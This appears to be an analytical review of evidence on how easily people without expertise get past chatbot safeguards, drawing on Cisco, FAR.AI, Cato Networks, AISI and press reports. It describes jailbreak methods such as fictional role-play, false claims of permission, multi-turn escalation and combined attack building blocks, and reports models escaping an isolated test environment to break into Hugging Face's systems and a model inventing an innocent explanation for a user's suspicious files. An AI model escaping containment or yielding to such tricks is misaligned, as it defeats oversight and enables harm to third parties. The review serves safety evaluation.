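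Open-weight models are the hardest problem for this argument, because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's filters. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI tests the leading ones as they come out and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. He expects misuse to move to these models if American companies all adopt the best safeguards. Closing the gaps in Grok and Gemini won't stop an attacker if an open-weight model is good enough for what he wants. The case for investment is therefore strongest for harmful tasks that only the best closed models can do. For open-weight models, Gleave hopes for other remedies, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

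### What a jailbreak adds

Anthropic and some security practitioners judge a jailbreak by what it lets an attacker do that he couldn't do before. When Anthropic published its draft severity scale, it illustrated the idea with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it when no other tool could, that would have been a severe failure. Getting a model to find it today gives an attacker nothing new because every security scanner already detects it.

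Blocking requests also does harm. Anthropic points out that defenders need to find flaws to fix them, and that the security community has long thought responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also argues for giving defenders advanced AI now, while it may offer them a temporary advantage.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, says an intruder has to avoid notice at every step, because a defender needs to notice only once. But if the defender's AI tools refuse to examine an attack, the investigation slows down and the intruder gains time. Talos wants each organisation to set its own limits on these tools and to be able to lift some of them when necessary.

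According to Gleave, OpenAI had this problem itself. During internal tests, its models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI investigated, closed models refused to help with the analysis, so OpenAI had to use an open-weight model. Biology has similar problems on a smaller scale. Gleave once asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, and the safeguards passed his question to a weaker model because it was about biology.

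If these premises are right, a developer should ask how much new harm a safeguard prevents and how much useful work it blocks. A jailbreak that gives people only what they can already get from other tools may not be worth blocking.

Anthropic made this argument to the US government in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same rule across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

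Anthropic then tested older and weaker models. Many found the same flaws, and all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. By that measure, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so it makes honest programmers' work harder to block something that Anthropic says attackers could get elsewhere. Anthropic believes both in wide safety margins and in judging jailbreaks by what they add to an attacker's abilities, and here the two ideas conflicted.

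Some practitioners think the added danger is still manageable. One of them, Liska, told SC Media that organisations following good security practice could handle attackers' use of AI, though he said this might change. He was speaking when OpenAI was still planning its trusted-access program, well before Astra. Many organisations also fall short of good practice. Gleave mentions hospitals that take more than a year to install security fixes, and an attack that would do little harm to a well-run bank could still do great damage to one of these hospitals.

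### The questions in dispute

The four views lead to different policies largely because their holders disagree, or lack good evidence, on five questions.

- Do people without special skills get past the safeguards in practice? The researcher in Cato's experiment had never written malware, but he worked in threat intelligence. Cisco and FAR.AI used attacks that specialists had prepared. None of this shows directly how the warehouse clerk would fare. Anthropic and OpenAI are counting on the difficulty of jailbreaking to stop people like him.

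- What do the tests measure? Cisco set out to test base models and let its attacks adapt during a conversation. FAR.AI tested models as developers serve them to outside programmers, usually with some extra protection, but fixed its attacks in advance. Cisco's finding that no model is safe and FAR.AI's finding that two models withstood everything could therefore both be correct.

- Do added layers hold, and at what price? The developers' case depends on different layers missing different attacks. Gleave warns that monitors that read a model's internal activity may tend to fail together, which would make the combination weaker than it looks. Legitimate users pay for false alarms whoever runs the filter. Cisco itself calls a filter that raises too many of them "an availability problem".

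- Does a chatbot's answer give someone a new ability? Cato treats a working password stealer as proof that the barrier has fallen. Anthropic would ask what existing tools could already do. These comparisons can give opposite answers about the same program, since the clerk may have no idea how to use a tool that any professional could pick up.

- Can outsiders check what developers claim? Anthropic reports that government researchers found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong, but the public has to take much of the evidence on trust. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable way to report them. Developers also disagree about what counts as serious. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reported what it considered a severe universal jailbreak, one company replied that fixing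 it wasn't on its roadmap, while another treated the same kind of finding as a top priority.

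## Whether people without expertise get past the safeguards in practice

The most direct test would be to have many people with no relevant skills seriously try to get dangerous help from a current chatbot, and count how many succeed. No published study seems to have done quite this. Most of the existing evidence comes from people who lacked one kind of knowledge but had another, or whose knowledge is unclear.

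### A professional's password stealer

The password stealer that Cato Networks announced in March 2025 is probably the best-known case. The researcher had the chatbots play characters in a detailed fictional world where writing the program was part of the story. TechRadar's *Not even fairy tales are safe* lists the models as ChatGPT-4o, Microsoft Copilot, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The same approach worked on products from three companies, so the weakness wasn't one developer's oversight. It looks like a case of competing objectives, since continuing the story conflicts with refusing the request.

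The demonstration shows that someone with no practice at writing malware could still get working malware in early 2025. But that practice was the only thing the researcher clearly lacked. A threat researcher knows what a password stealer has to do, how to check that it works and what to ask for when it doesn't. Cato also presents the fictional approach as a new technique that its own team discovered, so the researcher had jailbreaking skill too.

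Cato goes much further and concludes that "any individual, anywhere" can now attack companies with off-the-shelf tools. One success by one security professional can't support that. Without a count of failed attempts, we can't work out even that researcher's success rate. The team also worked in a controlled test environment, so nobody had to get the program onto a stranger's computer, evade antivirus software, or collect the passwords without getting caught. A much better test would have been to give the same task to fifty people from Cato's accounts and sales departments and report how many ended up with a working program.

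### Criminals' own logs

Cisco Talos studied people who, in many cases, were really trying to commit crimes. In August 2026, it published an analysis of logs from AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which save the user's requests on the computer where they run. The hackers had accidentally exposed these logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

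Talos found that users mostly got past the safeguards by claiming to have permission, and it found no sophisticated technique for tricking the models. Some users said they owned the equipment, and others said they were taking part in a hacking contest or a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays people to report flaws in its software. The models often accepted these claims without proof.

One user was building a system to send email to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected, calling the plan "phishing-adjacent" because many recipients had never signed up for the service emailing them. When the user said the addresses came from his own old website, the model withdrew its objection entirely and made up an innocent explanation for file names that contradicted his claim.

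The clearest case of missing domain expertise is an operator who wanted to run denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. The operator knew what the tool should do but, judging by the questions in the log, had little idea how its code worked. The operator claimed to be testing the protection on a home network. After some questions about the target, the model accepted this and wrote a basic version of the tool. It began to object only when the operator wanted changes and many outside devices appeared in the log to be connecting. The operator, who seems to have controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, insisted that the devices were virtual machines, but the model kept objecting.

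Even this late, the model's resistance hindered the operator, who couldn't program and so needed its help every time the tool broke. Each repair now meant arguing with the model again. An experienced programmer could have continued working on the half-finished tool without it.

When an apparent novice asked for an attack on one company's systems, the model responded with a warning that this would be illegal without authorisation and a request for evidence of permission. At times, though, repeating that the work was for a bug bounty was enough to get the model to help again. Another user spent a long time trying to get past a model's repeated refusals, then switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work quickly.

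People's results after getting past the safeguards depended heavily on their skill. Talos found that novices could put together malicious tools that worked, but the tools did little and the novices couldn't improve them. One user with some security knowledge but less programming experience had a model build and run a password-guessing tool. The tool tried about 1.9 million passwords, and the log records no successful login.

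A French-speaking user did better. Talos rates this person as a novice-to-intermediate programmer but a more capable intruder. Using tools built with AI, the user scanned 9,180 internet hosts and collected information, including passwords and code, from 54 systems. This suggests that the models could make up for weak programming more easily than for not knowing how to run an intrusion. Talos recovered no conversation in this case, so it's unclear whether the model ever refused.

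Talos doesn't give a refusal rate, and its sample couldn't provide a reliable one. Suppose a thousand novices ask for attack tools. Nine hundred give up at the first refusal, and the other hundred get their tools and put them on a server. An investigator who later searches exposed servers will find only people from the second group, so the safeguards will look useless even though they stopped 90% of the novices. The criminals in the sample may also be less skilled than most, since they left their logs open to the internet.

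Some of the users may also have been honest. Even with the whole log, Talos often couldn't tell whether someone was testing a client's systems or using that as a cover story. Nick Biasini, a senior technical leader at Talos, told Axios that he had hoped for more protection but that the models were "in a tough spot" because they also have to support professional security researchers.

### Questions about poisons and pathogens

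For biology and chemistry, the closest equivalent to these logs is a Wall Street Journal investigation published on 25 July 2026. It found that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, beginning in the summer of 2025. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, interprets the Journal as describing real use rather than testing. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons. Biology and terrorism experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI employees thought even a high-school biology student could follow some of the instructions.

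Kim Hee-won (2026) reports in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo that a user asked ChatGPT in early 2026 how to make ricin, a highly toxic substance, and said it was for killing their parents. ChatGPT gave detailed instructions. Whether or not the user was serious, the request took no jailbreaking skill, and refusal training should easily have prevented the answer.

It's hard to tell how typical such failures were. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and the published accounts don't include the number of similar questions it refused. OpenAI can only have counted people it noticed, so others may have received answers too. The comparison with a high-school student describes how easy the answers were to follow, so it doesn't show who asked for them. The users could have included crime writers and bored teenagers as well as people who meant harm, and some may have known a lot of chemistry.

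OpenAI may also have chosen to allow some of the answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would hinder health researchers. OpenAI has since tightened its biology refusals considerably, as Astra's results show, so these cases are weak evidence about ChatGPT at the end of 2026.

OpenAI banned the users but didn't notify the authorities. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) points out that US law didn't require it to. OpenAI said it refers cases to the police when it finds a credible danger. Banning an account doesn't necessarily stop the person behind it. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Killer Apps* cites a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account months earlier, after staff flagged signs of possible violence,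 but had not alerted the police.

The New York Times had investigated similar answers in April 2026, in an article The Star reprinted as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Scientists provided most of the evidence, giving the reporters more than a dozen conversations with chatbots. One scientist asked a Google research tool for a protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic. He received 8,000 words of instructions that contained errors, but he thought they could still significantly help someone with bad intentions.

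These scientists had the domain expertise that a novice lacks. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who supplied several of the conversations, has also probed chatbots for years, sometimes posing as a crime writer or an ethicist. A novice might have asked vaguer questions and got vaguer answers, or not noticed the errors.

But a chatbot may also supply some of the questions. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company hired to test a chatbot before release, said it answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". If chatbots do this reliably, their users need less expertise to get started.

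The reporters' own attempts are closer to what an ordinary user might do. They tried a standard jailbreak, and ChatGPT then discussed details of a lethal virus. They also asked Claude about a microbe that threatens crops. Claude refused and suggested switching to an older version, which takes no skill. The older version described the conditions in which the microbe would do the most damage. Anthropic said it offers the older model deliberately, because older models are less likely to provide harmful information. But the reporters had help with the biology, because Esvelt had already pointed them to both organisms.

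OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all said that the conversations didn't contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the one about the pandemic virus.

The newspaper also reported that police in the Indian state of Gujarat had arrested a physician and accused him of trying to extract ricin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. An investigator said the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, according to public reports, the information he wanted was already online. A physician isn't a complete novice, and the case doesn't show whether he had to get past a refusal.

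### Testers posing as ordinary users

Journalists and campaign groups have tested chatbots themselves to see what an ordinary person would get. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) describes a test of one simple jailbreak that any user could send. The jailbreak got harmful answers from OpenAI's o4-mini 93% of the time and from GPT-5-mini 49% of the time. Two open-weight OpenAI models gave clear instructions in 243 of 250 attempts. The full GPT-5 refused in all 20 attempts. Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok also refused a set of questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

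Twenty refusals in a row are encouraging but don't rule out a fairly high failure rate. If GPT-5 had a 14% chance of answering each request, independently of the others, it would still refuse all twenty about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Free users could also end up with the weaker model without trying, because ChatGPT switched them from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini after ten messages in five hours. The jailbreak worked on GPT-5-mini about half the time.

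Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, reviewed ten of the answers about biological weapons, all from one of the open-weight models. Individual steps often looked correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together. The jailbreak let the reporters get these answers without jailbreaking skill, but someone without expertise in biology would probably not notice this problem.

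Other testers used no jailbreak. In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings. They tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that eight of the ten were willing to help, and that about three quarters of all responses gave some assistance. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers. DeepSeek ended a conversation about choosing a long-range rifle by wishing the user "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

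This test differed from the biology cases because advice about rifles is easy to find and often harmless. The chatbots failed by giving it to a child who had signalled a violent purpose, but a real attacker could leave that purpose out. Pearl mentions a report that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, a question no reasonable refusal policy would block, and then used the motorcycles in an attack.

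In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, announced a larger test of 27 models in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*. It used more than 2,300 simple, single-message requests based on real terrorist cases. The German broadcaster DW reports that 32% of the requests produced usable information, rising to 42% when the testers presented the same questions as research. Claiming to be a researcher takes almost no jailbreaking skill, yet it made a useful answer nearly a third more likely. The same kind of unverified claim worked for the people in Talos's logs. The figures combine results from all 27 models, so they don't show how any one model would respond.

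The people in these cases differed in what they knew, and so did the value of what they got.

| Who asked | Domain expertise | Jailbreaking skill | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cato Networks' researcher | Security work, but no malware coding | Yes | Working password stealer, in a test environment |
| Denial-of-service operator in Cisco Talos's logs | Little programming knowledge | Little; mainly false claims | Basic attack tool, then resistance |
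| ChatGPT users in the Wall Street Journal's report | Unknown | Unknown | Some accurate instructions |
| Scientists in the New York Times's report | Yes | Some had practice | Detailed answers, some with errors |
| NBC News reporters | Probably little | One simple jailbreak | Instructions; those an expert checked were unlikely to work as a whole |
| Campaign groups' testers | Posed as ordinary users | None needed | Some help in many cases |

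None of these people needed system knowledge. The denial-of-service operator is the only person in the table who clearly lacked domain expertise, appears to have meant harm, and left a record of what happened next. In each of the other cases, a professional supplied a missing skill, the person's background or intentions are unknown, or nobody tried to use the answer.

### How ordinary people try

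Trying to get round a refusal is common. Grosse and Ebert surveyed a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in summer 2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025). About 36% used a chatbot at least once a week. Of the 906 regular users who completed the main survey properly, a quarter had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. If the same share holds for all weekly users, about one British adult in eleven had tried this.

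Most of these people gave ordinary reasons, such as curiosity, fun or wanting information. Grosse and Ebert counted any attempt to overcome a refusal as jailbreaking, because people may do it without knowing the word, so the quarter includes many who wouldn't consider themselves attackers. The survey didn't measure whether the attempts worked, and the refused requests could have been about anything, including a rude joke. Still, most people who push back against a refusal are probably harmless, which makes account monitoring harder.

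People who try to get past the safeguards tend to use simple methods. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, a 2025 study of real chatbot conversations, found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary chat, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. Toxic replies also became less common over time, while users' methods stayed much the same. According to the study, this suggests that defences are improving faster than amateur attacks, but that could change if new methods from academic research spread. Toxicity mostly concerns offensive language, though, so fewer toxic replies don't necessarily mean less help with malware or poisons.

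People without expertise can sometimes get past safeguards with simple methods. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) found, in an experiment with 92 people from varied backgrounds, that even inexperienced participants could develop successful jailbreaks for the models of that time. Researchers at Penn State studied entries to a public contest in which people used plain, intuitive prompts to get biased answers from chatbots. The contest is weaker evidence that such prompts can get dangerous help, because developers guard much more heavily against biological weapons than against stereotypes.

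The most relevant recent study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found that safeguards "failed to meaningfully impede" people without biological training on dual-use biology tasks done at a computer. But developers may allow their models to help with dual-use tasks, so the result doesn't show that these people could have got help that was clearly forbidden. It also doesn't show that they could have used such help in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), access to chatbots didn't improve novices' completion of the main sequence of laboratory tasks.

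## What systematic tests find, and why their results differ

Nobody counted the failures in most of the cases above, so we can't tell from them how often safeguards hold. Systematic tests can measure this because the testers send the same attacks to many models and record every result. Cisco's and FAR.AI's results seem to conflict mostly because the two used different requests, attacks and definitions of success. Specialists designed the attacks, so the results are limited evidence of how well safeguards hold against people without special knowledge.

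### One message or several

In a study for Cisco, Conley and Chang sent 2,006 single messages to each of 15 closed models, 30,090 in all, and made another 6,986 attacks over several turns. Across the models, the attack success rate ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single messages and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The table shows eight of the models, starting with the most vulnerable to multi-turn attacks.

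| Model | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

A company comparing only single-message results would clearly prefer GPT-5.4 to Nova 2 Lite, but GPT-5.4 failed three times as often in the multi-turn attacks. Conley and Chang therefore want developers to publish both failure rates. They also suggest manually reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, which was the case for eight of the 15 models.

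Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn tests must differ in more than the number of turns, because Amazon's models resisted attacks much better over several turns. An attacker in a conversation can always open with the single message and carry on if it fails. If Cisco had used the same requests and tricks in both tests, the attack success rate should have been at least as high in the multi-turn test for every model. Some of GPT-5.4's ninefold rise may therefore come from other differences between the tests, and not from letting the attacker keep talking.

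The multi-turn rates are also too imprecise to justify two decimal places. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks. If these were independent, Opus 4.5's 11.16% would have a margin of error of about 3 points. But Cisco grouped the attacks into conversations of about five, and attacks in the same conversation may tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the margin would be about 6 points. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 went from 3.6% to 16.2%. The 16.2% is too close to Opus 4.5's result to show that the newer model was weaker.

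Some differences are far too large to be chance. Turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate by 44.83 points under otherwise identical conditions. This fits OpenAI's case for training models to reason about a request before answering. But this is only one model, and its multi-turn rate with reasoning on was still the third highest of the 15.

Cisco's multi-turn attacks followed five approaches. Across all models, role-play succeeded most often (29.89%) and gradual escalation least often (20.04%). Within each approach, the success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. An attacker would therefore have gained much more from choosing the right model than the right approach, and switching chatbots takes no jailbreaking skill.

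Many of the successful attacks obtained something much milder than help with a weapon. Among single messages, the models failed most often on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The multi-turn attacks included attempts to extract a model's system instructions, which succeeded 41.33% of the time, though Anthropic publishes its own. Only two of 54 attacks about bomb threats succeeded. Attacks about murder succeeded 61.33% of the time, but there were only about five attempts per model, too few to rank the models.

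Conley and Chang warn against reading any of these rates as a measure of how often misuse happens in real life. Cisco deliberately included prompts that tend to succeed, to put the models under pressure. Conley and Chang also used Cisco's existing labels of success and failure without judging the answers again, and they give no error rate for them.

Cisco's earlier study of open-weight models found even higher rates. According to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, attacks spread over several messages succeeded 25.86% of the time against a Google model and 92.78% of the time against one from Mistral, the lowest and highest rates in the study. These attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-message attacks.

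### The 88% in the headlines

In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* put an attack success rate of 88% in its headline. The article, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, describes a test in which Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation.

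The 88% almost certainly comes from the May study. The Next Web gives a range of 8% to 88% for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, which matches the May study's number of models, companies and multi-turn range. If so, the 88% is for Grok, which isn't one of the three chatbots in the biological test, and it covers everything Cisco asked about, including profanity.

The Next Web doesn't report a separate success rate for biology, how many attempts the researchers made, or whether the answers contained more than a textbook would. The experts who called some of ChatGPT's answers dangerously accurate had read real users' conversations, not Cisco's. The biological test shows that skilled people could get three leading chatbots, in a short conversation, to discuss something they should have refused. It doesn't show how often that works or whether the same approach would work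 for other questions.

### FAR.AI's search for reusable jailbreaks

FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are rarer than jailbreaks that work on a single request and more useful to an attacker. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak building blocks, such as ways of framing a request or disguising its wording, and had software combine them. They tested the combinations on requests in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

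A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one field (54 of 72). The threshold is a judgement, but varying it between 60% and 90% did not change the ranking of the models.

Half of the requests were openly harmful, and the other half asked for technical details without stating a purpose. FAR.AI had outside experts check that the technical requests had little or no legitimate use, so that a model couldn't reasonably treat them as innocent. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures often have industrial uses.

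Trying all 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests and four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so FAR.AI tested in stages. It first tried each combination on eight requests per field. If a combination worked on at least four of them, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new requests in that field. If it worked on at least 12 of those, FAR.AI tried it on all 72 requests in the field.

Software picked 1,000 of the combinations at random. One experienced red-teamer put together the other 500, leaving out building blocks that rarely work. The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one field.

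| Model | Of 1,000 random combinations | Of 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

About one in 16 random combinations was universal against Grok. Someone picking combinations at random would have an even chance of finding a universal one within 11 tries against Grok and within 39 against Gemini.

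Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But the expert's attacks on Grok and Gemini mostly worked best in the same fields as the random attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean exactly the same order).

FAR.AI also tested some older models and found that newer versions weren't always safer. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal in biology against Grok 4.3, compared with none against Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, at least as many were universal against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3.

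### What the prices mean

FAR.AI calculated the cost per universal jailbreak, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, by dividing its spending on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost for Grok at $24 for cyberattacks alone.

A real attacker wouldn't need 63 jailbreaks. He needs one, and he needs to know that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which is roughly

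cost = price of one attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

They also adjusted it for near-duplicates, because an attacker is less likely to come across one of ten variations on a single trick than one of ten different tricks. The result depends heavily on how the attacker searches. A careful attacker tries each combination on a few requests and drops the failures early, while a wasteful one makes about a hundred attempts with every combination.

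| What the price covers | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's average spending per universal jailbreak | $58 | $278 |
| One jailbreak for one field, dropping failures early | $102–206 | $307–581 |
| One jailbreak for one field, testing everything fully | $719–954 | $1,900–6,200 |

The last two rows leave out biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model. All the figures cover the cost of running the models and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a particular criminal would pay.

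### What finding nothing can prove

If 0.3% of all possible combinations were universal, the chance of drawing 1,000 at random and finding none would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than three in a thousand combinations are universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

That result is strong evidence that someone who tries a few dozen random combinations is unlikely to find a universal jailbreak. It is weaker evidence that the models are safe, because the building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations. If 0.3% of those worked, there would be some 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The expert's failure with 500 chosen combinations makes that many seem unlikely, but neither search could rule out a few.

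FAR.AI's minimum price of about $14,000 for the two stronger models comes from the same reasoning. The researchers found no combination that worked, so they assumed the highest success rate consistent with that result and calculated what an attacker would have to spend at that rate. The minimum therefore depends partly on how many combinations FAR.AI tested. If it had tested twice as many and still found nothing, the figure would have roughly doubled, even with the same models.

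Grading errors matter here too. Every answer had to pass three automated graders, one scoring how fully it complied, one whether it addressed the request, and one how much of the expected harmful detail it contained. FAR.AI's staff then judged 600 answers themselves and rechecked every case where they and the graders disagreed.

FAR.AI's graders wrongly passed only 2.3% of failed attempts, far fewer than the lenient judge in Biroli's experiments. People confirmed 188 of the 196 answers that the graders had passed. But the graders missed 23.6% of real successes overall, and a third of those in biology.

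These misses make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. If the graders miss nearly a quarter of a jailbreak's successes, the jailbreak has to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. One that works on 80% of requests would score about 62% and probably not count. FAR.AI may therefore have overlooked jailbreaks that would be very useful to an attacker, including some for the two models where it found none.

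Nobody knows how many successful jailbreaks the graders miss on the strongest models, because the human check included almost no successes on those models. FAR.AI's staff first marked five GPT-5.5 answers as successful jailbreaks, though the graders had rejected all five. When reviewers looked again without seeing the earlier verdicts, they decided that none of the five was a success. With so few candidates, a model's record can depend on how a reviewer judges a handful of answers.

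The staff who did this checking were experts in red-teaming, not in chemistry or biology. They judged whether an answer was specific and relevant enough to be useful, but didn't check whether it was correct.

### Whose skill the random search measures

FAR.AI describes its headline prices as those for a low-effort attacker. The software does remove one kind of skill, which is knowing which building blocks work. It picks them at random, like a person who tries things without understanding them.

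But that person would have to start with the 67 building blocks, and getting those took expertise. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that anyone could find some of them online in about fifteen minutes. Those are usually in their original wording, however, which Timm and colleagues expected to work less well because developers block attacks that circulate widely. The team rewrote most of the methods, tested them, and worked out which could be combined. Some of the methods also change parts of the input that a person typing into an ordinary chat window can't reach, such as the system instructions.

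The attacker also needs a way to tell when a jailbreak has worked. FAR.AI had graders and lists of what a harmful answer should contain, while the warehouse clerk would have to read hundreds of answers about a subject he doesn't understand. The random search therefore represents someone who has no jailbreaking skill but relies heavily on other people's. This could become realistic if somebody published a similar toolkit, or if one person used one and posted the jailbreak it found.

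FAR.AI's *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* covers known and easily discovered combinations of these building blocks, but Version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the attack in response to the model's replies. A model that meets the standard should be able to stop people who copy and recombine published tricks, but might still fail against a skilled person who keeps adjusting the attack.

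The same research also included a baseline test that is much closer to what a persistent but unskilled user might try. The researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times without any jailbreak, and counted a request as answered if any try succeeded.

| Model | Openly harmful requests answered, of 180 | Technical requests answered, of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 |
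| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 15 |

As far as the graders could tell, even the two models that were easy to jailbreak refused every openly harmful request ten times in a row. This is some of the best evidence that safeguards hold against people who just keep asking. Retrying helps little when the chance of success on each try is close to zero.

The 15 requests that Grok answered were precise technical questions with no stated purpose, and a person needs some domain expertise to write one. This suggests that a chemist with no jailbreaking skill might get an answer from Grok that the clerk would not, because the chemist's question doesn't sound like a threat.

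### Time as a measure

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models in partnership with their developers, measures how long its experts need to break a system. The roughly 40-fold rise that Davies reported, from 10 minutes to 7 hours, comes from these tests, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes in more detail. In both tests, the red-teamers were looking for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse.

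Breaking the two models took different kinds of work as well as different amounts of time. For the first model, the red-teamers found and applied an attack that was already public, but they had to invent one for the second. This difference is the most important part of the result for attackers without jailbreaking skill, because they could have copied the public attack just as the experts did. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the second one.

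AISI has broken every system it has tested, even though its definition of a universal jailbreak requires answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. A tester who counts any harmful-sounding text as a success would therefore need less time to break the same systems.

Progress has been uneven across types of harm and across companies. Davies cited a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Breaking recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. AISI has also found systems that answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

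Davies calls the time needed to break a safeguard a rough measure. It depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and a method that took 7 hours to find may take minutes to reuse. It also differs from the hours that developers report spending on red-teaming, which measure how long people looked, whether or not they found anything.

The 40-fold increase comes from only two models, both among the better defended, and both tests concerned biology, which companies protect most heavily. AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, so it doesn't show whether the institute's experts would also break Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July 2026.

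### The Resilience Gap

Another way to measure a jailbreak is to send the same requests with and without it. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, proposed a standard test of this kind for MLCommons, an association that develops industry benchmarks. They define the Resilience Gap as

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without attack − share of safe answers under attack

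If a model answers safely 95% of the time normally and 75% under attack, its gap is 20 points. The requests and graders stay the same, so only the attack changes. Cisco's single-message and multi-turn rates can't be compared this way, and neither can OpenAI's ordinary refusal and jailbreak scores for Astra.

The test by Goel and colleagues is better suited than most to studying unskilled attackers, because a person without jailbreaking skill could plausibly send much the same prompts. It uses widely shared jailbreaks and bases its requests on two types of user, one naive and one technically aware.

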